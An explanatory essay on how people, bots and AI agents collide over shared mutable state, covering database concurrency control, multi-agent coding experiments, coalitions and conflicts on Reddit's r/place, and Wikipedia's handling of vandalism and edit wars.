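# How large populations of autonomous agents coordinate or fight over shared mutable state

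## What is shared mutable state, and why do agents collide over it?

Shared mutable state is anything that several actors can read and change, where each change alters what the others find. The term comes from programming, where it usually refers to a file, variable or database record that several programs use at once, but it applies more widely. Examples include a document that a dozen colleagues have open, a wall that anyone may paint, and a fishery, where every boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. A single change to shared state is called a write, whether it is a saved edit, a coat of paint or a landed catch.

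The actors may be people, bots (programs that follow fixed rules) or AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools). They collide in three ways: they overwrite each other's work by accident, they disagree about what the state should contain, or they each take a little too much from a shared supply. Computer science has good remedies for accidents but much less to offer for disagreement and overuse.

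### Accidents

A bank account has a balance of 100. Ana wants to pay in 20 and Ben wants to pay in 30, and both start at about the same time.

| Step | Action | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana reads the balance and sees 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Ben reads the balance and sees 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Ana adds 20 to the figure she read and saves 120 | 120 |
| 4 | Ben adds 30 to the figure he read and saves 130 | 130 |

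The account should hold 150 but holds 130, although nobody miscalculated and no error message appeared. If Ben had saved first, it would hold 120. Ana's deposit is a lost update, a write that disappears because another actor, working from an older version, saved over it. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) illustrates the anomaly with these same figures.

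A result is usually considered correct if it matches what the actors would have produced by working one at a time in some order, and any order is acceptable. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) sets out this definition formally. If Ana's deposit is A(x) = x + 20 and Ben's is B(x) = x + 30, then B(A(100)) and A(B(100)) both equal 150. Results of 130 and 120 are incorrect because neither order produces them.

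Text disappears in the same way. *Editing the Web* (Nielsen and LaLiberte, 1999) describes two people, Ron and Shirley, who open the same web document. Ron saves, then Shirley saves, and Ron's edits are lost because Shirley never saw them. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with AI agents. One agent speeds up a function in a code file while another fixes a bug in a different function of that file, and whichever saves second erases the other's work.

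Agents can collide without both writing to the same item. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live cluster of servers where a faulty update had left three services on a bad software version. One agent listed the services that needed repair. The other, assigned to make a trial copy of one of them, read its current version, which was still bad, and built the copy from that. About two seconds later, the first agent repaired the three services on its list, which did not include the new copy. Both agents reported success, but the cluster was left with a copy of the bad version, ready to receive live traffic at the next release. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up on the good version.

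AI agents are prone to collisions because a language model may reason for seconds or minutes between reading a file and changing it, as Yang and colleagues point out, while the change itself takes milliseconds. Suppose other actors write to a file at random moments, once a minute on average. The chance of at least one write during a gap of t minutes is 1 − e^(−t), which is roughly 0.02% for a ten-millisecond database operation and 86% for an agent that thinks for two minutes. Agents also read widely, often searching a whole codebase, so more of what they rely on can go out of date. Lyu and colleagues note that a value, once read, stays in the agent's working text as a fixed premise until something prompts the agent to check it again.

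People have the same problem. Someone who keeps an encyclopedia article open for ten minutes while editing leaves just as long a gap between reading and writing. In this respect an AI agent resembles a human editor more than banking software, which is one reason to expect some of what human communities have learned to apply to agents.

It is harder to say how often such accidents cause agents' failures. Yang and colleagues cite an audit that attributed 36.9% of failures in multi-agent systems to misalignment between agents, which they trace to stale reads and inconsistent state. That figure looks like an upper bound, because the category includes other breakdowns between agents besides changing the same resource unaware of each other.

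### Disagreement and overuse

Now suppose that Ana wants the wall blue, Ben wants it red, and each knows what the other has painted. If Ben paints red over Ana's blue, that is not a lost update, because he chose to cover her work. Ana may respond with a revert, a write that undoes someone else's write and restores an earlier version, and Ben may revert her in turn. Crowds fought over designs this way on r/place, Reddit's shared pixel canvas, where they could see what they were covering.

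Agents can overuse a shared resource even when they all know its current state and agree on what it should be. A fishery is a common-pool resource, a stock that anyone in a group can draw on and that shrinks with use. Every skipper may know exactly how many fish remain and want a healthy stock next year. Each still benefits from casting one more net, while the whole fleet shares the resulting loss. Even if the boats went out one at a time and recorded every landing correctly, they could still deplete the fishery.

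### Locks, version checks and merging

Engineers have three basic ways to prevent accidents, and the bank balance is enough to show how each works.

A lock is a temporary exclusive right to change one part of the state. Ana takes the lock, reads 100, saves 120 and releases it. Ben has to wait until then to take the lock, read 120 and save 150. The lock has to cover the reading as well as the saving. If Ana and Ben lock the balance only while saving, both can read 100 before either saves, and one deposit still disappears.

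Locks also cause problems. Two actors can deadlock, each holding something the other needs and waiting forever. People forget to release locks on documents they have decided not to edit, or lose their connection while holding one, so most systems let an administrator or a timer break a lock. Nielsen and LaLiberte concluded that a system with locks still needs some way to detect lost updates. Above all, locking makes everyone wait to prevent conflicts that may never happen. Kung and Robinson calculated that two processes each picking one of n records at random need a lock only about once in every n operations.

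Their alternative was optimistic concurrency control, which lets everyone work freely but rejects a write if the state has changed since the writer last read it. Suppose the balance has a version number, say 7. Ana and Ben both read "100, version 7". Ana saves 120 on condition that the version is still 7. It is, so the save succeeds and the version becomes 8. Ben tries to save 130 on the same condition, and the system refuses. He reads again, sees 120 and saves 150. This works well when conflicts are rare. Under contention, when several actors try to change the same part of the state at about the same time, one actor may fail repeatedly. For that case, Kung and Robinson proposed letting the failing actor run alone while everyone else waits, which amounts to locking the whole database.

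Both remedies work well only when waiting and retrying take little time and computation. For AI agents they take a lot, because an agent may hold a lock through minutes of reasoning, and a rejected write may waste minutes of work. Lyu and colleagues tested both remedies on ten workloads in which agents contended for the same state. With no control, the agents passed only 13% of trials. Locking prevented the errors but was only 1.04 times as fast as having the agents take turns. Optimistic control ran at 0.93 times the speed of taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that language model providers charge for. The workloads were designed to cause contention, so these problems should be less severe in ordinary work.

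Merging lets both actors finish and then combines their changes. Git, the system in which most programmers keep their code, compares both new versions with their common ancestor and keeps every change that does not overlap with another. If one side changes the balance from 100 to 120 and the other changes the same line to 130, Git reports a merge conflict because it cannot combine the two changes automatically. A program can avoid this conflict by storing the changes instead of the totals. Automerge, a library for merging documents, has a number type, described in its *Counters* documentation, that treats each deposit as an addition, so any copy that receives both deposits reaches 150. Even when no lines overlap, the merged code may not run. Merging also does not work for a live server cluster, because nobody can make a private copy of one and merge it back later.

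All three remedies can produce 150 because Ana and Ben would both accept that total. But Ana might instead think the balance should be 150 while Ben thinks it should be 50. With a lock, they take turns and the later write wins. With a version check, the system rejects Ben's first attempt, but he can then read Ana's 150 and knowingly replace it with 50. After a conflict, the web editor that Nielsen and LaLiberte described let users either fetch the latest version and merge by hand or override it. With merging, Git leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. According to Automerge's *Conflicts*, such a case has "no well-defined resolution", so the library picks the same arbitrary winner on every copy and keeps the losing value on record.

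The formal definition of a correct result doesn't resolve the conflict either. If Ana's write sets the balance to 150 and Ben's sets it to 50, the final balance is whichever value was written last, and both outcomes count as correct. Deposits would give the same total in any order, but here the order determines the final balance, so Ana and Ben are in conflict over whose write comes last.

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) reports 180 trials in which four AI agents wrote to a single shared item, such as a plan for an investment portfolio. With a version check and retries, 53% of attempted writes went through, against 25% without. But the final text contradicted itself in all 90 trials with the check and in 77 of the 90 without it. One agent would set the share of equities at 65%, the next would set it at 60%, and the check kept both. When each agent had its own item to write, all 600 runs produced coherent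 text, with or without the check. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, and a language model judged whether the text contradicted itself. No human verified its judgments, so the gap between 77 and 90 deserves little weight. The high rate of contradiction in both conditions matters more, because it shows that saving more of the agents' contributions did not make those contributions agree.

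Technical controls can help prevent overuse once somebody has set a limit. Berenson and colleagues describe a work schedule that may not exceed eight hours. Two actors each see seven hours booked and each add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. A strict enough control would reject the second task, but it couldn't establish that eight hours was the right limit or get anyone to accept it.

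### Five questions about a shared space

What happens in a shared space depends a good deal on its rules and its physical facts. Five questions cover most of them.

| Question | Painted wall | Shared document | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write? | Anyone with paint | Anyone with the link or an account | Anyone with a boat, or licence holders only |
| How often? | As often as time and paint allow | Without limit, unless the host sets one | By season or quota, where these exist |
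| Can anyone undo a write, and at what cost? | Yes, by repainting, at about the cost of the original | Yes, in seconds, if the host keeps old versions | No; only regrowth replaces a catch |
| Who sees the history? | Nobody, apart from old photographs | Usually every editor | Regulators see reported landings and estimate the rest |
| Who can exclude others? | The owner, with difficulty | The owner or administrators | A state or local association, if it can patrol |

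The effort needed to undo a write matters most when it differs from the effort needed to make it. A mural takes days to paint and a minute to ruin, so one vandal can keep many painters busy. On a document with saved versions, one editor can clean up after many vandals. The live systems that AI agents act on are often more like the mural, because changes take effect immediately. Lyu and colleagues address this by having each tool register, before it acts, an action that would reverse its change. This works for changing a server setting but would not work for sending an email.

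The answers also depend on one another. A host may impose a rate limit, which caps how often one account can write, but this restrains an actor only if the host can tell actors apart. In a Sybil attack, one actor gains influence by operating many accounts that appear separate, and the cap then restrains honest users more than the attacker. Bans have the same problem when new accounts are free.

### Swarms and open populations

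Studies of AI agents cover two quite different situations, swarms and open populations. In a swarm, one operator runs many AI agents toward one goal. An open population consists of actors with different owners and goals, none of whom controls who else takes part.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, describes how Carlini set 16 copies of the company's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. Each agent locked the task it was working on by putting a small text file in a shared folder. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents mostly resolved them. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. Carlini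 then had an established compiler build most of the kernel's files and the new compiler build the rest, chosen at random, which gave each agent different bugs to find.

In an open population, nobody can reassign the painters of a public wall or rewrite the aims of everyone who edits an encyclopedia. Participants have to persuade, outlast or exclude each other, or agree on rules and find someone to enforce them. A swarm's agents may still contradict one another, as Khan's did, but their operator can decide who is right. Swarms therefore provide evidence mainly about accidents and how to divide up work, and little about how AI agents with opposed owners would behave.

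The two can also overlap, as when several companies each send a swarm to work on the same public codebase. Each swarm has one operator, but no one operates all of them. An observer can then learn very little from the number of accounts about how many separate interests are involved.

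## What did crowds do with Reddit's shared canvas?

On 1 April 2017 Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of topic forums called subreddits, opened r/place, a blank canvas of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Anyone who already had an account could recolour any single pixel, but then had to wait, usually five minutes and at times up to 20, before placing another. Reddit set four general rules (be creative, be civil, follow the site's usual policies, post no personal information) and gave no goal. Nobody owned any part of the canvas, and undoing a change to a pixel took one placement, the same as making it. Only Reddit's staff could exclude anyone. The event stopped without warning after 72 hours.

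Reddit ran r/place again in 2022 and 2023 and enlarged the canvas during each event. Both times, Reddit ended the event by limiting players to white, so the players erased the canvas themselves. In *How Millions Coordinate at Scale*, Wu and Silva (2024) compared the three editions using Reddit's logs of every write.

| | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 72 hours | about 85 hours | 125 hours |
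| Final canvas, in pixels | 1,000 × 1,000 | 2,000 × 2,000 | 3,000 × 2,000 |
| Colours | 16 | 16, rising to 32 | 8, rising to 32 |
| Writes in the logs | 16.6 million | 149.6 million | 122.7 million |
| Labelled pictures at the end | 1,588 | 10,885 | 6,244 |

### How many people played

Wu and Silva count 1.17 million accounts for 2017, which placed about 14 pixels each, and 108 million for 2022. Reddit reported 10.4 million users and 160 million pixels for 2022, according to Mediaweek's *Reddit reveals 2022 highlights in annual Reddit Recap*.

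Reddit's figure is almost certainly right. It works out at 15 pixels per player, close to the 2017 average, while 108 million players would have placed only 1.4 each. The hourly figures also support it, since 1.7 million people placed pixels in the busiest hour of 2022, according to the Reddit recap quoted by Carrico (2022) in *Digitized Love, Pixelated War, and the Joy of Discovery in r/Place*. Reaching 108 million would have required a crowd close to that size day and night, with nearly everyone playing for about an hour and never returning. Wu and Silva don't explain their number. They may have counted the same account again in each batch of data, but this is a guess.

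Their 2023 count, 78.6 million accounts with 1.6 writes each, looks wrong in the same way. The problem also affects their average coalition sizes, 9,925 people in 2022 and 12,585 in 2023. Both numbers equal the doubtful player count divided by the number of labelled pictures, so they don't measure how many people worked on a typical picture. The largest coalitions they report, 1.1 million people in 2022 and 4.8 million in 2023, may be inflated too. The 2017 data are much more reliable, and most of what follows comes from that year.

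### Claims, borders and treaties

One person placing a pixel every five minutes would need about 35 days to fill a 100 by 100 picture, even without interference, so anyone who wanted to make a picture needed help. Within the first day, players had formed coalitions, groups whose writes serve the same design. Many grew out of existing subreddits for countries, games and sports teams, while new ones formed around simple goals, such as turning one corner of the canvas blue. Wu and Silva found that a subreddit's size did not reliably predict how much its members painted. Big gaming forums painted less than national groups and groups created for the event.

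*Instruction vs. emergence on r/place* (Litherland and Mørch, 2021) is a close study of one picture, a copy of the *Mona Lisa* that appeared about 23 hours into the event. Litherland and Mørch combined the log of writes with discussions on the subreddit of the group behind the picture, and one of them had taken part in the event as an observer. Over the three days, 76,774 accounts placed 243,103 pixels in the rectangle the picture came to occupy, or about 15 placements for each pixel in it.

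The *Mona Lisa* group worked from blueprints, images showing which colour belonged where. It also used them to set out its agreements with neighbours. At about hour 27, a visitor from the group guarding a Swiss flag offered to help with the painting if the *Mona Lisa* group left the flag alone. Within 40 minutes, a prominent member posted a new blueprint with the flag inside the picture. Three hours later, another member proposed painting the subreddit's address beneath the portrait to attract recruits, and newcomers soon said they had found the group that way. A visitor from Rainbow Road, a group drawing a rainbow stripe across the canvas, suggested giving the portrait a frame that included the stripe.

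The *Mona Lisa* group's frame would cover a pineapple and a cannabis leaf that a cannabis subreddit had placed around the point 420, 420, a number with special meaning for its members. The subreddit's members asked for the frame to go around their drawing, arguing that they had been there first. An influential member of the *Mona Lisa* group refused and called them hard-headed. By hour 47 the frame had covered the leaf and the pineapple, but both were back on top of the frame in the final canvas.

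Within a day or so, players had invented borders, envoys, claims of first possession and exchanges of labour for territory, none of which were in Reddit's instructions. Elsewhere on the canvas, French and German players settled a border dispute by turning the contested strip into a neutral zone with a European Union theme and a peace dove. Litherland and Mørch argue that the few hard rules made this possible, because limited space forced groups to deal with their neighbours and the timer forced individuals to deal with each other. They did not test this by changing a rule, and the later editions changed too many things at once to serve as a test.

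Groups also had no way to enforce the agreements except by painting more. The *Mona Lisa* group added nothing new in the last 18 hours, but players placed a quarter of all the pixels in the rectangle during that time, as the group defended the picture against vandals. The *Mona Lisa* is a favourable case, because Litherland and Mørch chose a recognisable picture with an active English-language forum, and a group that lost everything on the first day would have left much less to study.

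### What size cost a coalition

Wu and Silva studied whole populations of coalitions. To compare them across the three editions, they used an atlas in which volunteers had outlined each picture on the final canvas and named the community behind it. They counted anyone who had placed at least one pixel matching the finished picture as a member. This rough test includes passers-by and leaves out everyone whose picture was gone by the end.

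Less than 7% of all writes survived to the end, mostly because each pixel keeps only its last write. With 16.6 million writes on a million pixels, at most 6% could have survived even if nobody had disagreed about anything, so the low rate isn't evidence of fierce conflict. The maximum was under 3% in 2022 and about 5% in 2023. Many of the overwritten writes matched the pixel's final colour.

A better sign of poor coordination is a wasted action, Wu and Silva's term for a write that gives a pixel the colour it already has. If two defenders notice the same damaged pixel and both repair it, the second repair uses up a turn that could have gone to another pixel. In all three editions, larger coalitions wasted a larger share of their writes, but the link with size was weaker in 2023 than in 2017. Over those years players increasingly used overlays, which display the blueprint on top of the live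 canvas, along with browser extensions, chat servers and bots. These tools probably helped, though Wu and Silva note that the players and the events had also changed.

The typical member of a large coalition also made fewer writes. Wu and Silva sorted coalitions into those with up to 100 members, those with 101 to 1,000 and those with more than 1,000, and took the median number of writes per member in each coalition. Small coalitions had much higher medians in every edition, most clearly in 2017. The data can't distinguish between two possible explanations. One is social loafing, the tendency of people to try less hard when many others share a task. The other is that a large, famous picture attracts more people who place one pixel and leave, and the loose membership test counts them as members, which lowers the median.

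Small groups also had trouble. *EA on r/Place*, a post-mortem by members of the effective altruism movement, describes how 160 of them managed to make one picture after several failed attempts.

Despite the drawbacks of size, players gathered in ever larger coalitions as the 2017 event went on. Wu and Silva wrote a program to find coalitions, including those that had left no trace on the final canvas. It divided snapshots of the canvas into patches of similar colour, joined neighbouring patches if the people who had painted them tended to place the same colours side by side, and linked the results from one snapshot to the next. The 39,879 coalitions it identified matched the volunteers' atlas with a score of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many individual boundaries must therefore be wrong, and nobody can check the coalitions that vanished.

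Coalitions tended to be larger at hour 48 than at hour 24, and larger still at hour 72, even after Wu and Silva adjusted for the number of people playing. They suggest that large groups cope better with sustained attack. Age may explain part of the increase, since a picture that lasts longer has more time to attract contributors.

### Who fought, and who won

*Understanding Community-Level Conflicts Through Reddit r/place* (Vachher, Levonian and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence that numbers helped. The team searched hours 24 to 39 of the 2017 event for patches where pixels kept changing, giving extra weight to pixels that flipped back to their previous colour. They found 23,111 conflicts, with a median length of five minutes. They then kept the 196 that lasted at least 100 minutes and where players' public posts showed which communities were involved.

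Some of these fights were about space. Bitcoin enthusiasts and French speakers clashed because their pictures were next to each other. Others continued old quarrels. Japanese and Korean communities fought over geopolitics, and fans of Arsenal football club replaced the badge of their rivals, Tottenham. All 196 conflicts involved more than two communities. In the fight over the logo of the video game *Heroes of the Storm*, for example, fans of two other games from the same publisher helped defend it, and fans of a competing game were among the attackers.

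The side with more people won 94% of the time. The median winning side had 423 players and the median losing side about 200. Winners were also slightly more active, placing 2.1 pixels per person against the losers' 1.7. Outnumbered losers would typically have needed to place another 4.6 pixels each to match the winners' total.

Part of this result follows from how Vachher and colleagues defined winning. They counted the colour that each pixel held for longest during the conflict as the winner, and a side that writes more will usually hold its pixels for longer. It is therefore unsurprising that no side won with both fewer people and fewer pixels per person. The definition does not determine whether winners' extra writes came from more people or more pixels per person, but they came mostly from more people.

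Vachher and colleagues credit the timer with stopping a few fanatics from outweighing a crowd, but this can only be part of the explanation. The median conflict lasted 4.6 hours, long enough for one person to place about 55 pixels, yet the average player on the losing side placed fewer than two. The timer limited the most devoted players, but most people stopped far short of that limit. The outnumbered side had plenty of unused turns but lacked people willing to stay and use them.

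### A model of a contested picture

A small calculation shows how numbers and information combine. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, attackers hit random pixels *a* times per minute, defenders make *d* writes per minute, and *x* is the share of the picture that is intact.

An attack does damage only when it lands on an intact pixel, so attackers ruin a·x pixels a minute. If the defenders also pick pixels at random, a write helps only when it lands on a damaged one, so they repair d·(1 − x) pixels a minute. The picture settles where damage and repair are equal:

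a·x = d·(1 − x), which gives x = d/(a + d)

Suppose 2,000 attackers and 3,000 defenders on r/place each place a pixel every five minutes. The attackers then make 400 writes a minute (a) and the defenders make 600 (d). The share of pixels that are intact settles at 60%, and 360 of the defenders' 600 writes a minute land on pixels that were already correct.

If the defenders have an overlay that marks the damaged pixels, they can repair only those, and each of their d writes fixes a pixel as long as any damage remains. If d is less than a, damage and repair balance when a·x = d, so x = d/a. If d is greater than a, the defenders can repair pixels faster than the attackers can ruin them, and the picture stays almost perfect. With the same 3,000 defenders, the intact share rises from 60% to nearly 100%. Starting from a blank patch, they would finish the picture in about 27 minutes under constant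 attack.

| Defenders' writes per minute (attackers: 400) | Intact share, random writes | Intact share, repairing only damage |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 50% |
| 300 | 43% | 75% |
| 600 | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 39,600 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The last row shows that without the overlay to locate damage, the defenders would need 198,000 people instead of 3,000 to keep 99% of the picture intact.

Attackers can use information too. If they hit only intact pixels while 3,000 defenders write at random, the intact share falls to 1 − a/d, or 33%. If both sides can see the whole picture and waste no writes, the side with more writes eventually takes the whole picture. That is close to what Vachher and colleagues observed, and it helps explain why groups put so much effort into recruiting.

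The model holds a and d constant, whereas real players slept, lost interest and called in friends. It treats all pixels as equally important, although a few black pixels across the face of the *Mona Lisa* do more harm than the same number in the background. Its attackers scatter their writes, while many real attackers were painting their own designs and had to coordinate too. It also ignores delays and the deals that kept some neighbours from attacking.

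Finally, it assumes that informed defenders never choose the same damaged pixel. Two defenders who each pick at random from n damaged pixels will collide with probability 1/n, the same probability Kung and Robinson calculated for database records. Collisions become more common as the damage shrinks, so a big crowd guarding a nearly perfect picture will waste many of its writes. Some of the waste that Wu and Silva measured in large coalitions may therefore come from having more defenders than were needed at that moment.

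### Could anyone tell which pictures would last?

Wu and Silva also tried to predict which 2017 coalitions would succeed. They gave a program a few facts about each coalition at 100 random moments, including when it had started, how large its picture was, how many people had worked on it and how varied its colours were. They used a generous standard for success: a coalition's picture had to end with at least 11% of the largest area it had ever covered.

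Wu and Silva scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a program finds most of the successes and is usually right when it predicts one. The score was 0.09 for moments in the first 48 hours and 0.67 after that. They conclude that outcomes were close to unpredictable early on and became easier to predict as borders settled.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because F1 also depends on how common success is. Only 13% of the early cases ended in success, against 38% of the late ones. If the program was tested on that natural mix, labelling every coalition a success would have scored 0.23 early and 0.55 late. The late predictions modestly beat this naive guess, and the early ones fell below it. When Wu and Silva required a picture to keep 57% or 71% of its peak area, the late score dropped to about 0.33, no better than the naive guess. But they also measured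 how well the program ranked coalitions from likely to unlikely to succeed, and the early predictions scored 0.39, against about 0.13 for a random ranking. The early facts therefore contained some information, but too little to pick winners confidently, and even late in the event it was hard to say which pictures would survive largely whole.

Individual histories fit this reading. The Blue Corner attracted a lot of work early on but later lost most of its territory. People attacked the American flag throughout, but it survived. A first attempt at the *Mona Lisa* failed before another group made the version that lasted. The program had no information about alliances, negotiations, planned attacks or conversations on other sites, which in 2022 often overturned the balance of numbers in minutes.

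### Streamers and bots

By 2022 players knew what to expect, so communities planned their designs from the start and organised on chat servers. The biggest change was the arrival of streamers, who broadcast live video to large audiences and could tell their viewers exactly where to paint. A coalition that had held its area for two days had no way to prepare for an attack by an audience that size. Félix Lengyel, one of the best-known streamers, who broadcasts as xQc, peaked at 233,000 simultaneous viewers. If one in ten of them had placed a pixel every five minutes, they would have made about 4,700 writes a minute, enough to cover a dozen pictures of average size.

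Streamers also made alliances. In what players called the Spanish-French War, a Spanish streamer needed more people to overrun the French flag. The Hustle's *The craziest art project in internet history* recounts that he promised fans of the South Korean band BTS he would help one of the band's videos reach a billion views if they joined in. The *Mona Lisa* group and the Swiss had traded labour for space on the canvas, but this streamer offered something unrelated to the canvas, so even a group with no stake in the picture could be drawn into the fight.

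Bots were present from the beginning. In 2017 players shared scripts that checked a picture against its blueprint and repaired it automatically, which provided the model's informed defence without anyone having to stay awake. Wu and Silva looked for bots by flagging accounts that averaged more than one write every five minutes, faster than the timer should have allowed. They found 235 such accounts in 2017, which made 0.3% of writes, and 1,457 in 2022, which made about 0.2%. In 2023 they found more than 160,000, which made 17% of all writes. The busiest account that year averaged 31 pixels an hour, when the limit was 12.

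These figures are minimums, and for 2022 the true number could be far higher. The test catches only accounts that placed pixels faster than the timer allowed, and a script that waits the full five minutes leaves the same kind of record as a person. Reddit also let people open as many accounts as they liked, so the timer couldn't prevent a Sybil attack, in which one person runs many accounts that look like separate people in the log.

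## How does Wikipedia contain edit wars and vandalism?

Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that volunteers write in more than 300 languages, and almost anyone can change almost any page. It receives about five edits a second across all languages, according to *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026). As on r/place, strangers with different aims work on the same thing. But Wikipedia has no closing date and keeps every past version of every page. It also has administrators, trusted volunteers who can block accounts and restrict who may edit a page.

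### From a bad edit to a block

Suppose someone replaces the article on pumpkins with an insult. Wikipedia's software first runs the edit through filters that look for things like swear words or text entirely in capitals. Depending on its settings, a filter warns the user, flags the edit for others to check or refuses to save it (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Protection from Evil and Good*). If the edit is saved, readers see the insult immediately, but the article's public history keeps the previous version and shows who made the change and when.

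On English Wikipedia, a bot called ClueBot NG is often the first to respond to vandalism. It estimates how likely each edit is to be vandalism and reverts the clearest cases. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that the bot was making more than 40,000 reverts a month in 2012, with a median delay of five seconds.

Volunteers deal with the subtler cases. Many keep a watchlist, which shows them the latest changes to pages they have chosen. Some use Huggle, a program that lines up suspicious edits from across the site and lets the user approve or revert each one with a click. Another tool, Twinkle, adds buttons to Wikipedia's pages for undoing all of someone's latest edits to an article and sending that person a ready-made warning.

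*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examines 12,666 edits by newcomers that were reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers reverted 1,375 of these themselves, typically within a minute. Others reverted the rest, with a median delay of 105 minutes. The edits include honest mistakes as well as vandalism.

If the vandal continues, the warnings become sterner, and eventually an administrator blocks the account. Wikipedia's blocking policy lists vandalism, spamming and harassment among the grounds for a block. First blocks are often short, and later ones can be permanent. These are graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.

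### Why cheap undo favours repair

A Wikipedia editor can restore 5,000 deleted words with one click, whereas every ruined pixel on r/place took a separate placement to repair. On Wikipedia, the speed of detection therefore matters most.

Suppose vandals hit an intact article *v* times a day on average, and each time the damage lasts *T* days on average. The article then alternates between intact spells averaging 1/v days and damaged spells averaging T days, so the share of time it spends damaged is

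T / (T + 1/v) = vT / (1 + vT)

An article that vandals hit once a day is in a vandalized state about 0.006% of the time if each bad edit is reverted in five seconds, and 6.8% of the time if reverting takes 105 minutes. These figures use median delays. The average delays are probably longer, because a few bad edits survive for months.

Editors can easily undo damage only if they recognise it, and a plausible false date may be harder to spot than an insult. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) cites earlier research showing that editors catch many hoaxes quickly, but researchers can measure detection time only for hoaxes that somebody eventually caught.

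Vandals can also click undo, but they usually lose because several people are watching and an administrator can block them. In a dispute between two established editors, neither side necessarily has these advantages.

### Four outages of ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used the outages as a natural experiment. While the bot was down, the median time before someone reverted a bad edit nearly doubled. Editors initially reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages. The share eventually rose to the same level as when the bot was running, according to a summary in The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's community newspaper.

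According to the same summary, the delay arose because bots made most of their reverts within a minute of the bad edit, and no other tool did that early work when ClueBot NG was down. Blatant vandalism, such as an insult, that the bot would have removed in seconds had to wait for a person. The doubled median probably understates how much longer such vandalism lasted, because it also includes subtler damage that would have waited for a person anyway.

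This is stronger evidence than most research on Wikipedia's defences offers, because vandals had no obvious reason to be more active when the bot failed. It shows that volunteers could do the bot's work, but more slowly. It doesn't measure damage that went unnoticed both with and without the bot, because it counts only reverted edits.

### How much of Wikipedia is at war?

An edit war occurs when editors who disagree repeatedly override each other's changes. A single revert is not an edit war, and can be part of a cycle that Wikipedia's editors often recommend, called "bold, revert, discuss", in which one editor makes a change, another undoes it and the two then talk. Counting all reverts would confuse edit wars with vandalism and with people correcting their own mistakes.

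Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, counted only mutual reverts, where two editors have each reverted the other. They detected reverts by looking for versions of an article that exactly matched an earlier version. For each pair of editors, they took the smaller of the two editors' total numbers of edits to the article. They then dropped the highest-scoring pair, added up the rest and multiplied by E, the number of editors involved in mutual reverts:

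M = E × Σ min(Nᵢ, Nⱼ)

Suppose Ana has made 200 edits to an article, Ben 150, Carla 80 and Dan 60. Ana has fought with Ben and Carla, and Ben has also fought with Dan. Each pair scores the smaller of its two edit counts, so the three pairs score 150, 80 and 60. Dropping the highest score leaves a sum of 140, and multiplying that by the four editors gives M = 560. Using the smaller count keeps vandals from adding much to the sum, because administrators usually block them after a few edits. Dropping the top pair means that a quarrel between two people scores zero.

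Yasseri and colleagues compared M scores with human judgments and set the threshold for a controversial article at 1,000. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) cites an independent comparison that ranked M among the most reliable measures of serious controversy.

In January 2010 the English edition had 3.2 million articles. About 12,000 of them, or 0.4%, scored above 1,000, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. The share was higher among heavily edited articles, at about 5% of the roughly 223,000 with at least 100 edits and 1,000 characters of text. The method misses wars in which each side rewrites the text instead of restoring an exact earlier version. It also assumes that articles with fewer than 100 edits were peaceful. Still, even several times as many controversial articles would be a small share of the encyclopedia.

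### War, truce and replacement armies

Yasseri and colleagues found three patterns among the controversial articles. In some, M rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off as the editors reached a consensus. Others alternated between war and truce. In a sample of 44 articles on settled factual subjects, chosen to limit the influence of news events, an average of about 1,300 edits separated one war from the next. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that new editors kept arriving who disliked the version their predecessors had settled on. In the third group, the fighting never stopped for long.

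Most edit wars either settled down or continued, and few articles alternated between war and truce. Every article with a score (M) above one million was in an endless war. Yasseri and colleagues take this as a sign that articles below one million can still reach consensus naturally. But M accumulates over an article's life and almost never falls, so a very high score is better evidence that an article has had a long war than that it will have one.

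Most edit wars involved few people, whereas long conflicts on r/place typically drew hundreds of players. In many articles, the five most combative pairs of editors accounted for more than half of M. M exaggerates this concentration somewhat because it gives extra weight to heavy editors, but the pattern suggests that restraining a few people could quieten many disputes. This would be less effective in the endless wars, where Yasseri and colleagues describe a steady supply of new editors replacing those who leave.

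### The three-revert rule

Wikipedia's edit warring policy forbids editors from making more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. Partial reverts and reverts of different material both count. Several reverts in a row count as one if nobody else edits in between. The limit doesn't apply to undoing obvious vandalism, reverting oneself, or removing libel about living people, but it still applies to editors who are right about a disputed fact. Editors who break the rule by accident should undo their own last revert.

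The three-revert rule is a rate limit on undoing other people's work, and it doesn't restrict ordinary writing. Administrators can tighten the limit to one revert, or to none, on particular pages or for particular editors. They usually block first offenders for 24 hours and repeat offenders for longer. The software doesn't detect violations, so somebody has to report them. Administrators can also block people who stay within the limit but keep fighting, for example by making a fourth revert just after the 24 hours are up.

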